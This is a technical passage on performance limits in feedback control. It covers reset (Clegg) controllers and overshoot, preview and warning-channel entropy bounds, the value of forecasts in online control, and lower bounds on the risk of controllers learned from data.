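The example also shows where the 1992 result stops applying. One of Dahleh and Shamma's two arguments assumes that the controller is smooth enough to linearise. For very small disturbances, a smooth controller behaves like its linearisation, and small disturbances matter as much as large ones in the worst-case ratio, so the linearised controller does at least as well. But the midpoint rule has a kink at zero. Halving every disturbance halves the action, so the rule is no closer to linear for small disturbances than for large ones. Miller (2005), in *Weighted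 Sensitivity Minimization in the Presence of an Uncertain Gain*, notes that the known advantage of nonlinear control here is for plants with several inputs and outputs.

### Unknown plants

Khargonekar and Poolla's result assumes a known plant, and it fails if the controller must also be robust. Suppose the plant is $k(z-2)/(z-3)$, with $k$ constant but unknown. A single linear time-invariant controller can stabilise the plant over a range of $k$ only if the highest value is less than 2.25 times the lowest. Khargonekar and colleagues built a controller that covers a tenfold range, from 0.5 to 5, by alternating between two rules. On odd steps, the input to the plant is −18 times the current output. On even steps, it is −108 times the previous step's output. Every two steps, the loop multiplies the plant's state by $9/(1+18k)$, which is 0.9 at $k = 0.5$ and about 0.1 at $k = 5$.

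That plant responds to its input within the same step, which makes the problem easier. For a plant with a one-step delay, they raised the permitted ratio from 1.116 to 1.45.

Miller went further for a class of continuous-time plants, showing that a periodic controller can come as close as desired to the best linear performance for every gain in a bounded range that excludes zero, even if the sign of the gain is unknown. In each period, the controller sends short test pulses into the plant, estimates the effect of the gain from the response, undoes the disturbance from the pulses, and then applies its correction. The estimate comes from dividing a very small change in the error by a very small number, so sensor noise, which the performance measure doesn't count, would probably be a serious problem in practice.

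Linear time-invariant controllers, however, stabilise plants with "unstructured" modelling errors, which have no particular form, as robustly as nonlinear time-varying controllers do. Poolla and Ting (1987) showed this in *Nonlinear time-varying controllers for robust stabilization* and point out that adaptive control therefore has no advantage for this problem. Georgiou, Pascoal and Khargonekar (1987) extended the result to related problems in *Nonlinear Time-Varying Controllers for Uniform Stabilization*.

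Periodic control can reduce robustness to modelling errors. Schmid (2008), in *Limitations of nonlinear periodic sampled-data control for robust stabilization*, takes any periodic controller, shifts its closed-loop response by each number of steps within the period, and averages the shifted copies. The average corresponds to a time-invariant controller. By the triangle inequality, the averaged response has a worst-case gain no larger than the original's, so the time-invariant controller tolerates modelling errors at least as large, and usually larger. That controller may still be nonlinear, so the result is an argument only against periodicity.

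The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty is plausible. A controller can find an unknown constant by experiment, but Schmid's modelling errors may be nonlinear and vary over time, so what a controller learns about them may soon be wrong.

### The Clegg integrator

Worst-case theory shows that some linear limits can be beaten but gives little idea of what a useful nonlinear controller looks like. J. C. Clegg proposed a simple one in 1958. A linear integrator adds up the error over time and is the usual way to remove a steady offset. Its gain is inversely proportional to frequency, and its output lags a sinusoidal input by 90 degrees. By Bode's gain-phase relation, any linear element without delays or unstable zeros whose gain falls at this rate has the same lag. Lag is undesirable because late corrections can amplify a disturbance, as in the toy loop.

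Clegg's integrator resets its output to zero whenever its input crosses zero. If the input is $\sin\omega t$, the output is

$$\frac{1}{\omega}\bigl(q(t) - \cos\omega t\bigr),$$

where $q$ is a square wave that is +1 when the input is positive and −1 when it is negative. The cosine is what an ordinary integrator would produce. The square wave is in step with the input, and its component at frequency $\omega$ is $(4/\pi)\sin\omega t$. Adding the two components at $\omega$ gives a gain of $1.62/\omega$ and a lag of $\arctan(\pi/4)$, or 38.1 degrees. The slope is that of an ordinary integrator, but, as Nešić, Teel and Zaccarian, in *Stability and Performance of SISO Control Systems With First-Order Reset Elements*, put it, the lag is 51.9 degrees smaller.

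A describing function keeps only the output component at the input frequency. This is an approximation, because the square wave also contains components at 3, 5, 7 and higher odd multiples of that frequency. The third harmonic is 26% as large as the component at the input frequency, and the harmonics together make up about 13% of the output's power.

### A step without overshoot

Nešić and colleagues write that no one demonstrated Clegg's predicted advantage over linear control until the 1990s. Beker, Hollot and Chait (2001), in *Plant with integrator*, gave a particularly clear example, in which a reset controller avoids the overshoot that linear feedback must produce.

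When the target jumps from 0 to 1 in a linear loop whose open loop contains one integrator, the total area under the error curve is $1/c_1$. This is also the steady error when the target moves at unit speed. We define the rise time $t_r$ so that the output stays on or below the straight line that climbs from 0 to 1 in $t_r$ seconds. The error then accumulates an area of at least $t_r/2$ during the rise. If $t_r > 2/c_1$, this area exceeds the total, so the error must later become negative, which means that the output overshoots.

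Now suppose a specification asks for a steady error of at most 1 on the moving target, a rise time of more than 2 seconds and no overshoot. No linear controller can meet it. A loop whose stability Beker, Hollot and colleagues (2002), in *Fundamental Properties of Reset Control Systems*, analyse does so easily:

$$\dot y = u, \qquad \dot u = -u + e, \qquad u \text{ resets to } 0 \text{ when } e = 0 .$$

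The output reaches the target after 2.42 seconds, when $u$ is 0.30. Without the reset, the output would overshoot by 16%. The reset sets $u$ to zero, so the plant stops and the error stays at zero. The rise time is 2.35 seconds, and the error on the moving target settles at exactly 1. The area under the error curve is 1.30 instead of the 1 that linear control would require. A linear controller would have to overshoot to cancel the extra 0.30, which the reset controller discards.

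In Beker and colleagues' other example, the plant is still moving when the reset occurs, so the reset reduces the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it. The plant is $(s+1)/(s(s+0.2))$ and the filter is the same. Solving their equations gives an overshoot of 73% without the reset and about 40% with it.

Zhao, Nešić and colleagues, in *Overcoming overshoot performance limitations of linear systems with reset control*, provide a general design. It covers linear plants with integrators or unstable real poles, provided that their zero dynamics are stable and the input acts directly on the rate of change of the output. If such a plant has an unstable pole at $p$, every stabilising linear controller satisfies

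$$\int_0^\infty e^{-pt}\,e(t)\,dt = 0$$

after a step in the target, where $e(t)$ is the error. The error must therefore change sign.

The controller measures both the error and its rate of change. When the output reaches the target, the controller resets to a value that makes the output back away at a small rate $\alpha$, so the output never crosses the target. This leaves an error that the designer can make as small as desired by reducing $\alpha$ and the minimum time between resets. No linear controller for these plants can match the target, even approximately, without overshoot. The reset design, however, requires knowing the sign of the initial error.

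Part of the linear rule applies to every controller. For the plant $\dot y = py + u$, starting from rest, the output stays bounded only if $\int_0^\infty e^{-pt}u(t)\,dt = 0$, so the *input* must change sign. Under linear control, the error must satisfy the same condition because the input does, but this no longer follows if the controller resets.

*Overcoming a fundamental time domain performance limitation* (2016) describes a variable-gain controller that, like a reset controller, meets an overshoot requirement that no linear controller can meet.

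### Reset control in precision machines

Recent experiments show these advantages in hardware too. In *Frequency-Domain Analysis and Design for Reset Feedback Control*, Zhang (2025) tested several designs on a precision motion stage. One that adjusts the timing of the resets had no overshoot, compared with 36% for an earlier reset controller and 64% for a linear one. Another, which filters the reset action to reduce the harmonics, improved steady-state precision by 51.8% over the earlier reset controller.

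In *Frequency-Domain Design of a Reset-Based Filter*, Hosseini, Quinten and colleagues (2026) worked on an industrial wire bonder, a machine that connects chips to their packaging about ten times a second. Its base frame vibrates after each movement, and the machine has to wait for the vibration to fade. An automatic tuner had already pushed the linear controller to its limits, so more gain at the vibration frequency would have reduced the phase too much at other frequencies. Hosseini and colleagues added the gain anyway and used a reset element to recover the phase.

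On long movements, the wait fell by 80.4% going forward and 50.5% going backward, and the root-mean-square error fell by 58.9% and 46.4%. The same filter did not outperform the linear controller on shorter movements, which excite a different frequency. A second filter, designed for both frequencies, improved on the linear controller for all three movements tested, though it reduced sensitivity less at the original vibration frequency.

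### Apparent escapes from the waterbed effect

Hosseini and colleagues also report a version of Bode's integral, taking the integral of $\ln|S|$ over the frequencies at which they had measured the plant. It was 9.83 for the linear controller and −7.46 for the reset controller, so the reset controller appears to avoid the waterbed effect.

But the second integral uses a different function, the pseudo-sensitivity. At each frequency, this is the largest steady-state error that a single sinusoid produces, divided by the sinusoid's amplitude. Unlike a describing function, it includes harmonics, although the calculation assumes that the harmonics cause no resets. Hosseini and colleagues checked that each controller reset exactly twice per cycle, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the assumption. Zhang uses a similar two-reset condition to decide when a describing function is reliable.

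Even a perfect calculation would leave a more basic problem. A nonlinear loop's responses to single sinusoids don't determine its response to other disturbances, and Bode's integral places no limit on them. Consider a controller with one step of delay that reconstructs the disturbance from past errors and its own corrections. If the disturbance is a single sinusoid, three past values are enough to predict the next one exactly:

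$$d_k = \frac{d_{k-1}+d_{k-3}}{d_{k-2}}\,d_{k-1} - d_{k-2},$$

as long as $d_{k-2}$ isn't zero. The controller can cancel every sinusoid completely, whatever its frequency, so its pseudo-sensitivity is zero everywhere and the integral is minus infinity. Yet it is of no use against white noise, which no delayed controller can reduce.

For Gaussian random disturbances, the entropy inequality still applies to a reset controller in any loop with at least one step of delay, because the controller is causal. The rules about phase and overshoot need not hold, since they assume a fixed linear relation between the error and the correction, which a reset breaks. The improvements on the wire bonder are consistent with both facts, because most of the error after a long movement was near one known vibration frequency.

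## Accounting for preview, prediction and side information

The entropy inequality assumes that the controller receives information about a disturbance only through the loop, after the disturbance has struck. But a LIDAR, which measures wind speed with a laser, can detect a gust before it reaches a turbine's blades, and a forward-looking sensor on a car can detect the next bump. Martins and colleagues calculated how much this early information relaxes the limit.

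### A warning channel

In their model, the disturbance starts some distance away and takes $m$ steps to reach the plant. An encoder near the source observes it and sends messages to the controller over a separate channel of capacity $C$. Animal sight and hearing work this way, and noise and limited resolution set the capacity. The disturbance comes from a stable linear filter driven by independent innovations. The controller may use any causal rule that combines the plant's output with the messages received so far.

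As before, the error is $e_k = d_k + u_k$, the starting state is $x_1$, and both the starting state and the controller's random choices are independent of the disturbance. Let $r^n$ be the list of warnings received up to step $n$. Then

$$h(d_k|d^{k-1},r^n) = h(d_k|d^{k-1},r^n,u^k,x_1) = h(e_k|e^{k-1},r^n,u^k,x_1) \le h(e_k|e^{k-1},x_1).$$

These are the same steps as in the proof without preview, but with the warnings added to what the observer knows. The first equality holds because the corrections contain no information about $d_k$ beyond what past disturbances and warnings already provide. Summing over the steps gives $h(d^n|r^n) \le h(e^n|x_1)$. The left-hand side equals $h(d^n) - I(d^n;r^n)$, so

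$$h(e^n) \;\ge\; h(d^n) + I(x_1;e^n) - I(d^n;r^n).$$

The last term is new. It is the information that the warnings contain about the disturbance, and in the long run it cannot exceed $C$ bits per step. Stability still forces $I(x_1;e^n)$ to grow by at least $\sum\log_2|\lambda_i|$ per step. For a Gaussian disturbance and an error with a settled spectrum, the result is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2 S(\omega)\,d\omega \;\ge\; \sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i| \;-\; C .$$

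Each bit of warning per step therefore lowers the causality bound by one bit. The capacity of the feedback channel limits how much attenuation the loop can achieve, but doesn't lower that bound.

The plant's linearity matters only for the sum over eigenvalues. Martins and colleagues note that the entropy inequality also holds for nonlinear loops with at least one step of delay.

### Sending the innovation

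A simple scheme attains the bound when the warning channel adds Gaussian noise. Suppose the channel accepts signals of variance up to 1 and adds noise of variance $N$, which gives it a capacity of $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1/N)$. With $N = 1/3$, the capacity is 1 bit per step.

The encoder inverts the disturbance's filter to recover the innovation, which has variance 1, and sends it unchanged. The receiver multiplies the received signal by $1/(1+N)$, here 0.75, to get the best estimate of the innovation, with error variance $N/(1+N) = 0.25$. It then passes its estimates through the disturbance's filter and subtracts the result from the disturbance when it arrives.

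The remaining disturbance has the same spectrum as the original but a quarter of its power at every frequency. If the plant is stable and the controller does nothing else, $S$ is ½ everywhere, and the reduction at one frequency causes no increase at another. If the plant is unstable, a linear controller can stabilise it in the usual way, which adds exactly $\sum\log_2|\lambda_i|$ to the average as long as the controller itself is stable. In a 2006 talk, Martins presented this choice of encoder as an ad hoc guess that turns out to be optimal.

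The result also implies that, for a Gaussian innovation of variance 1, the error variance is at least $4^{-C}\prod|\lambda_i|^2$.

| Warning (bits per step) | Error variance, stable plant | Error variance, one pole at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0625 |

One bit of warning per step exactly offsets the cost of a pole at 2.

### Why lead time is missing from the bound

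The travel time $m$ does not appear in the result. A longer lead time lets the encoder send at most $mC$ extra bits before the disturbance first arrives, which is negligible per step over a long run. The bound therefore holds for every lead time, but a controller may need a long one to approach it.

The Gaussian scheme needs no extra lead time because it sends each innovation separately. If a digital link carries one noiseless bit per step and the warning comes just before impact, the encoder can do no better than report the sign of each innovation. The controller then subtracts 0.80 from positive innovations and adds 0.80 to negative ones, which leaves an error variance of 0.36, while the bound is 0.25. With two bits per step, the lowest achievable variance is 0.12, while the bound is 0.0625. If the warning comes much earlier, the encoder can compress a long block of innovations together,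 which brings the variance as close to the bound as desired.

Lead time also matters if corrections are slow to take effect. A warning one step ahead is of little use if the actuator takes five steps to respond. Martins and colleagues leave open the problem of including lead time, which they describe as very difficult.

### Three meanings of "prediction"

People use "prediction" for three different things, and only one of them relaxes the bound.

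A controller can predict a disturbance from the disturbance's own past, as in the autoregressive example $d_k = 0.9\,d_{k-1}+v_k$. The entropy rate already accounts for this predictability, so prediction can help the controller reach the floor of 1 but can't lower the floor.

Side information is a sensor reading or message correlated with the coming innovation $v_k$. If the signal and the innovation are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, the signal provides $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits and lowers the floor to $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.5 provides 0.21 bits and lowers the floor to 0.75. A full bit requires a correlation of 0.87.

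Finally, a controller may have trained on many disturbances of the same kind. If it starts with a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the error variance is 1.84. Training can correct the coefficient and reduce the variance to 1, but no further, because the next innovation is independent of the training data.

This last argument applies only when the innovation is fresh. If a simulator replays the same recorded wind in training and testing, a large network can memorise the recording, and its weights then contain information about the future wind. The argument also doesn't apply to a disturbance that only looks random, such as the chaotic signal in an earlier section, because a controller that has learned the rule behind it faces no innovation. A trained controller that seems to beat the floor may therefore have memorised the test data or found structure that the engineer's model of the disturbance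 left out.

### Tracking a target known in advance

Preview also helps a plant follow a moving target. In *Optimal tracking performance*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2001) derived expressions for the smallest tracking error and found that preview is especially useful when a plant has non-minimum-phase zeros, which stop it from producing certain outputs.

The plant $y_k = u_k - 2u_{k-1}$ from an earlier section shows why. Its outputs must satisfy $\sum_k 2^{-k}y_k = 0$, where $k=0$ is the first step at which the controller can act. If the target is a pulse at that step, the tracking error therefore has at least 75% of the pulse's energy. If the controller knows about the pulse $p$ steps ahead, the pulse's weight in the sum is only $2^{-p}$, and the minimum error energy falls to $0.75\times4^{-p}$ of the pulse's energy. This is 19% with one step of preview, 4.7% with two and 0.07% with five.

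This requires the plant to move early. With five steps of preview, the best output starts at −0.023, in the opposite direction from the pulse. Middleton, Chen and Freudenberg (2004), in *Tracking sensitivity and achievable H∞ performance in preview control*, describe the same effect for a target that jumps to a new value. Preview allows the output to settle quickly with a small undershoot well before the jump. They also find that with a finite preview, non-minimum-phase zeros constrain the design in essentially the same way as in ordinary feedback. In the example, the error falls by a factor of four with each added step of preview but never reaches zero.

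The warning-channel bound contains no term for the plant's zeros because, in that model, the disturbance and the correction enter the plant at the same point. The zeros therefore don't stop the controller from cancelling the disturbance. Martins and colleagues expect the zeros to appear in bounds for more general layouts.

### How the value of a forecast falls with distance

The warning-channel bound also puts no penalty on corrections. Research on online control usually penalizes them, and then the forecast horizon matters. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear plant whose controller sees the next $k$ disturbances exactly and is penalized for both the squared state and the squared correction.

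Take $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, with independent disturbances of variance 1 and a cost of $x_t^2+u_t^2$ per step. Their formula gives an average cost of 1.62 without preview. Seeing the current disturbance before acting reduces it to 0.62. Seeing two disturbances reduces it to 0.47, seeing three to 0.45, and seeing all future disturbances to only 0.447. An exact preview of a real number contains infinitely many bits, so the information bound no longer restricts the controller. Some cost remains because the $u_t^2$ term penalizes corrections.

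Each further step of preview is worth about a seventh of the one before. A correction made early has mostly faded by the time the disturbance arrives, because the stable closed loop shrinks any deviation to 0.38 of its size at each step. In this example, the total cost over a million steps is only about 0.24 higher with eight steps of preview than with perfect foresight. In general, the number of preview steps needed to keep this extra cost, called the regret, below a constant grows with the logarithm of the running time. The result also holds when an adversary picks the disturbances from a bounded set.

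For disturbances that are correlated over time, the optimal rule in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* has separate terms for the disturbances that the preview reveals and the expected values of later ones. This distinction matters in one of the paper's examples, where all disturbances equal $w$ or all equal $-w$, with equal probability. One step of preview is as good as infinitely many, but the first disturbance would reveal the rest even without preview, so preview only helps in choosing the first control action.

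*Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers* (Liu and Seiler, 2026) proves a similar limit for worst-case performance. As the preview gets longer, the best preview controller's worst-case cost approaches that of a controller that knows the entire future, and the preview controller's regret goes to zero.

### Forecasts with errors

Real forecasts are noisy, and their errors usually grow with the forecast horizon. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) bounds the regret by the sum of two terms. The first decays exponentially with the length of the forecast window. The second grows with the forecast errors, but errors in more distant forecasts have exponentially less weight.

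A controller that treats its forecasts as exact should ignore the poor ones. For plants with one state variable, *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) recommends using only forecasts whose error, relative to the size of the disturbance, is below $(1-F)/(1+F)$, where $F$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each step of the closed loop. For the plant above, the threshold is 45%, so if the errors for the current disturbance and the next two are 0%, 20% and 80%, the controller should use the first two forecasts and drop the third. The rule minimises an upper bound on cost that nobody has shown to be tight for inexact forecasts, so it is a guideline rather than a limit.

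The paper also covers delayed observations, where each exact forecast cancels one step of delay. Without forecasts, the performance loss from delay can grow exponentially with the number of delay steps if the plant is unstable.

Forecasts help reinforcement-learning policies in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (2025) tests a policy that charges and discharges a battery at a wind farm. Its savings grew as the forecast horizon rose from one step to four, and fell roughly in proportion to the forecast error. Policies with longer horizons were more sensitive to error, but at a relative error of 30%, every policy with forecasts still beat the one without.

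A forecast's error is nevertheless a poor measure of its value. Suppose a signal equals the coming innovation plus independent noise of variance 3. Subtracting the signal directly raises the error variance from 1 to 3, but dividing it by 4 first lowers the variance to 0.75. In the autoregressive example, a forecast of $0.9\,d_{k-1}$ is fairly accurate but gives the controller no new information, while a badly calibrated instrument that reads $-10\,v_k$ would let the controller cancel the disturbance completely.

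*Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* (Lin, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measures "prediction power", the reduction in control cost from using forecasts optimally instead of ignoring them. Prediction power depends on the statistical dependence between forecast and disturbance, and the paper shows that even weakly dependent forecasts can produce significant gains.

The effect of a forecast error on the predicted cost also depends on the plan under consideration. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) gives an example in which the cost includes the squared distance from a target. If the forecast of the mean disturbance is off by 0.1 and the plan would end 5 units from the target without the disturbance, the predicted cost is off by 1. If the plan would end exactly on the target, the same error has no effect on the predicted cost. In a simulation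 with a trained forecaster, however, a correction that weighted errors by this effect cut costs by 2.6%, while a generic correction of the same complexity cut them by 3.2%.

Planners use learned world models to simulate the results of their actions. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that lowering such a model's average prediction error is neither necessary nor sufficient for better control. The planner needs accurate cost estimates for the plans it is considering, and those plans may lie far from the data used to compute the average error.

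Some forecasts concern the task instead of the disturbance. In *Predictive Online Disturbance-Action Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Jiang, Li and Xie (2026) give the controller short-term forecasts of future cost functions, which might specify how much accuracy will matter compared with smooth motion. Their regret guarantee holds when the forecast window and the memory both grow with the logarithm of the running time. Such forecasts can improve a controller's choices, but they do not change the entropy bound unless they also contain information about future innovations.

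### When the agent influences the source

The derivation assumes that the agent does not affect the disturbance. If the agent can affect the source of the disturbance, the first equality fails, because the agent's past actions may contain information about the next disturbance.

This can create the appearance of free attenuation. Suppose the agent sends the source a random number $s_k$ of variance 3 at each step, and the source adds it to the next disturbance:

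$$d_k = v_k + s_{k-1}.$$

The disturbance has variance 4. The agent remembers $s_{k-1}$ and subtracts it, which leaves an error of variance 1. This only removes a disturbance that the agent caused, and the error is no smaller than if the agent had done nothing. The sensitivity-like function is still ½ at every frequency, as if the agent had received one bit of warning per step. The relevant lower bound depends on the uncertainty in $d_k$ given both past disturbances and the agent's own actions, which here is the uncertainty in $v_k$.

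An agent can also make a real improvement by weakening the disturbance, as a vehicle does when it slows down over bumps. If an action halves the standard deviation of the innovations, the floor falls from 1 to 0.25, just as it would with one bit of warning. An engineer can't tell the two cases apart from the error alone, and also has to measure the disturbance while the policy is running, because a recording made under another policy may have a different entropy rate.

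Some guarantees cover a source that reacts. In *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information*, an adversary chooses each disturbance in response to what has happened so far, and the controller's cost stays within a constant factor of the best possible cost for the same sequence of disturbances, plus a fixed additive term. This comparison doesn't account for the possibility that a different controller might have provoked a milder sequence. Forecast guarantees can also fail when the source reacts. Preciado's certificates allow some situations to become more common than others, but they require the distribution of outcomes in each situation to stay the same. If a change in the agent's policy changes how the source behaves, a forecaster that was reliable under the old policy must be validated again under the new one.

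## Accounting for a plant that must be learned from data

Most of the results so far assume that the designer knows the plant. If the designer has only noisy measurements of it, we also need to ask how close a controller built from a finite amount of data can come to the one that full knowledge would allow. Two papers from 2026 give lower bounds on the gap between them, and one describes a waterbed effect over possible plants instead of frequencies.

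### Risk

Let $\theta$ be an unknown parameter of the plant, such as the strength of an actuator. A controller's excess cost is its cost minus that of the best controller for the same plant. Because the data are noisy, a learning method can produce a good controller from one data set and a poor one from another. The method's risk, $R(\theta)$, is the expected excess cost of the controller it produces when the true parameter is $\theta$.

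No method has the lowest risk for every plant. For example, a method that ignores the data and always returns the best controller for $\theta=0$ has zero risk when $\theta=0$ but may do very badly otherwise. *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods by their average risk over a range of plants. It gives every plant the same weight and doesn't divide by the length of the range, so the average risks below are integrals of $R(\theta)$ over that range.

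Their first example involves only estimation. A sensor reads a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Using the reading itself as the estimate gives a risk of 0.5 at every $\theta$, which totals 1.0 when integrated over the range. Always guessing 0 gives a risk of $\theta^2$, which totals 0.667. The Bayes estimator, which averages the values of $\theta$ in the range weighted by how probable each makes the reading, totals 0.392. The lower bound from He and colleagues for any estimator is 0.372.

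### The Cramér-Rao bound

The figure of 0.372 comes from the Cramér-Rao bound, a limit on the precision of estimates. Let $p(z;\theta)$ be the probability density of the data $z$. The derivative of $\ln p$ with respect to $\theta$ is called the score, and its mean square is the Fisher information $I(\theta)$. The information is large if a small change in $\theta$ noticeably changes which data are likely. A reading with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ has information $1/\sigma^2$, and the information from independent readings adds up.

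Suppose that an estimator's mean is $\theta+b(\theta)$, where $b$ is its bias. Differentiating this mean shows that the covariance between the estimate and the score is $1+b'(\theta)$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the variance of the estimate is at least $(1+b')^2/I$. Adding the squared bias gives

$$R(\theta)\;\ge\; b(\theta)^2+\frac{(1+b'(\theta))^2}{I(\theta)} .$$

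An unbiased estimator has $b=0$, so its risk is at least $1/I$. An estimator that always returns 0 has $b=-\theta$ and $b'=-1$. Its variance is zero, but its squared bias is $\theta^2$.

Every estimator has some bias function. He and colleagues find the function that minimises the integral of the right-hand side, and no estimator's total can be lower than that minimum. For the sensor, the calculus of variations gives

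$$b^*(\theta)=-\sigma\,\frac{\sinh(\theta/\sigma)}{\cosh(1/\sigma)},\qquad \text{total}=2\sigma^2\bigl(1-\sigma\tanh(1/\sigma)\bigr),$$

which is 0.372 for $\sigma^2=0.5$. This bias pulls estimates towards the middle of the range. At $\theta=0$ the integrand is 0.15, all of it variance, and at $\theta=\pm1$ it is 0.39, all of it squared bias.

The method predates its use in control. Ben-Haim and Eldar (2008), in *A Lower Bound on the Bayesian MSE Based on the Optimal Bias*, extended it from one unknown parameter to several and proved that the bound becomes tight when the data are very precise or very noisy. Between those extremes it can be slightly loose, because no real estimator may have the optimal bias function. The Bayes estimator minimises the expected squared error, so the lowest achievable total in the sensor example is 0.392.

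### Two control problems

In control, the learner has to choose an action. If $h(\theta)$ is the best action for plant $\theta$ and an error in the action costs $W(\theta)$ times its square, the bound becomes

$$R(\theta)\;\ge\; W(\theta)\left[b(\theta)^2+\frac{(h'(\theta)+b'(\theta))^2}{I(\theta)}\right].$$

He and colleagues first apply this to feedforward control, in which the controller picks an input $u$ once and doesn't correct it. The plant multiplies $u$ by an unknown $\theta$ between 0 and 2. The cost, $(1-\theta u)^2+5u^2$, penalizes large inputs and outputs far from 1. If $\theta$ were known, the best input would be $\theta/(5+\theta^2)$. The learner has one measurement $z$ of $\theta$, with noise variance 1.

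| Method | Input | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the reading as exact | $z/(z^2+5)$ | 0.178 |
| Add caution, using a Gaussian weighting of plants | $z/(z^2+5.5)$ | 0.173 |
| Tune the amount of caution to the range | $z/(z^2+7.31)$ | 0.163 |
| Minimise the average risk directly | weighted average over plants | 0.039 |
| Lower bound | | 0.038 |

The last method almost reaches the bound, but most of its advantage comes from knowing the range of plants. A constant input of 0.158, chosen without looking at the reading, has a total of 0.052, which beats the first three methods. Those methods choose a negative input whenever the reading is negative, although a negative input is not the best choice for any plant in the range.

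The second problem is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard benchmark in which the controller measures the whole state and minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. He and colleagues simulate the plant $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+e_k$, with $(A,B)$ in a disc of radius 0.4 around $(0.5,0.5)$, and give the learner 20 steps of data. The method that minimises average risk again has the lowest total of the four tested and stays close to the bound. A Bayesian method that assumes $(A,B)$ is probably near the centre does better there and worse towards the edge.

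They approximate the loss in this problem, and the approximation is accurate only when the learned gain is close to the best one. A gain that makes the loop unstable has an infinite true cost but a finite approximate one. In their simulations, however, the true excess costs followed a similar pattern.

The bound rises where $B$ is small and $A$ is close to 1. He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Fisher information and conclude that plants that are hard to identify are also hard to control. Their formulas only partly support that explanation. The information about $A$ grows as $A$ approaches 1, because the state then varies more, and the information about $B$ is the same for every plant. At $A=B=0.5$, their bound for unbiased controllers is about 0.036. Lowering $B$ to 0.1 raises it to about 0.13, although the data are nearly as informative. This is mainly because the best gain then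 changes almost six times as fast with $B$, so the same error in $B$ does more harm.

### How far the waterbed analogy goes

If a method's risk is below the bound's integrand for some plants, its risk must be above the integrand for others. He and colleagues call this a waterbed effect and compare it to Bode's integral. But Bode's integral is an equality and this bound is one-sided, so a method that is far from the bound can improve for every plant at once.

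The sensor example shows this. Suppose the estimator uses any reading between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces any other reading with the nearer of those two values.

| Estimator | Risk at $\theta=0$ | Risk at $\theta=\pm1$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading as it stands | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Reading cut off at −1 and 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Bayes | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.392 |

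Clipping the raw reading lowers the risk at every $\theta$, and so does replacing it with the Bayes estimator. But any estimator that beats the Bayes estimator at some $\theta$ must do worse at others. Bode's integral, by contrast, imposes such a tradeoff even on improvements to a badly tuned linear controller, unless the controller has unstable poles that a redesign could remove.

The total also depends on which plants the designer includes and how much weight each gets. If the designer knows that $\theta$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound per unit of range falls from 0.186 to 0.069 with the same sensor. The frequency axis in Bode's integral leaves no such choice. (No-free-lunch theorems remove the choice in another way, by averaging over all possible problems.)

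The clearest difference is that the bound shrinks as data accumulate. Averaging ten readings cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and lowers the bound from 0.372 to 0.078. Averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.009. By contrast, a plant with a pole at 2 contributes 1 bit per step to Bode's total regardless of how much data is collected.

The two limits are therefore additive. Risk is the excess over a controller designed with full knowledge of the plant, and that controller is still subject to Bode's integral. Data can remove the excess, but they can't let a linear controller beat the limits that apply when the plant is known.

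### Learning from partial observations

In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) study the LQG problem, in which a linear plant has Gaussian noise, its sensors show only part of the state, and the cost is again on squared states and inputs. The learner gets data from $N$ separate experiments, builds a controller and then runs it without further changes. Lee and colleagues don't average over a chosen range of plants.

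In *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023) use the local minimax excess cost, which is the worst expected excess cost among plants within a small distance of a given plant $\theta^\star$. If they considered only $\theta^\star$, a method could have zero excess cost by ignoring the data and always returning the optimal controller for that plant. Including every plant would be too pessimistic, because they show that for plants with one state variable, the worst case over all stable plants is infinite even though the controller sees the whole state.

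The 2026 bound combines two quantities. The curvature $H$ is the second derivative of the cost with respect to the parameter that the designer assumes, taken at the true value. The Fisher information $F$ measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameter. If the experiments are numerous enough, then for every learning algorithm

$$\text{local minimax excess cost}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(H F^{-1}\bigr).$$

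With a single parameter, the right-hand side is $H/(4NF)$. A short calculation gives the same expression up to a factor of 2. An estimation error of $\delta$ adds an excess cost of about $\tfrac12H\delta^2$, and by the Cramér-Rao bound, an unbiased estimate from $N$ experiments has a mean-square error of at least $1/(NF)$. Substituting this bound for $\delta^2$ gives $H/(2NF)$. The actual proof uses the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the Cramér-Rao bound that also covers biased methods.

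The ordinary method of estimating the parameter by maximum likelihood, then designing the controller as if the estimate were exact, attains $H/(2NF)$ in the long run, provided that the resulting controller stabilises the plant. Lee and colleagues call their bound asymptotically tight on this basis. The bound has the right rate, but it differs by a factor of two from what this method achieves.

The bound doesn't apply when data are scarce. In that case, a fixed, cautious controller may have a lower excess cost than any controller the learner could build from the data.

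### How fragility becomes a demand for data

The learner needs at least $H/(4Fg)$ experiments to bring the excess cost below a target $g$. If the plant is fragile, meaning that a small error in the model makes the controller much worse, then $H$ is large and the learner needs a lot of data, unless the experiments are informative enough to make $F$ correspondingly large.

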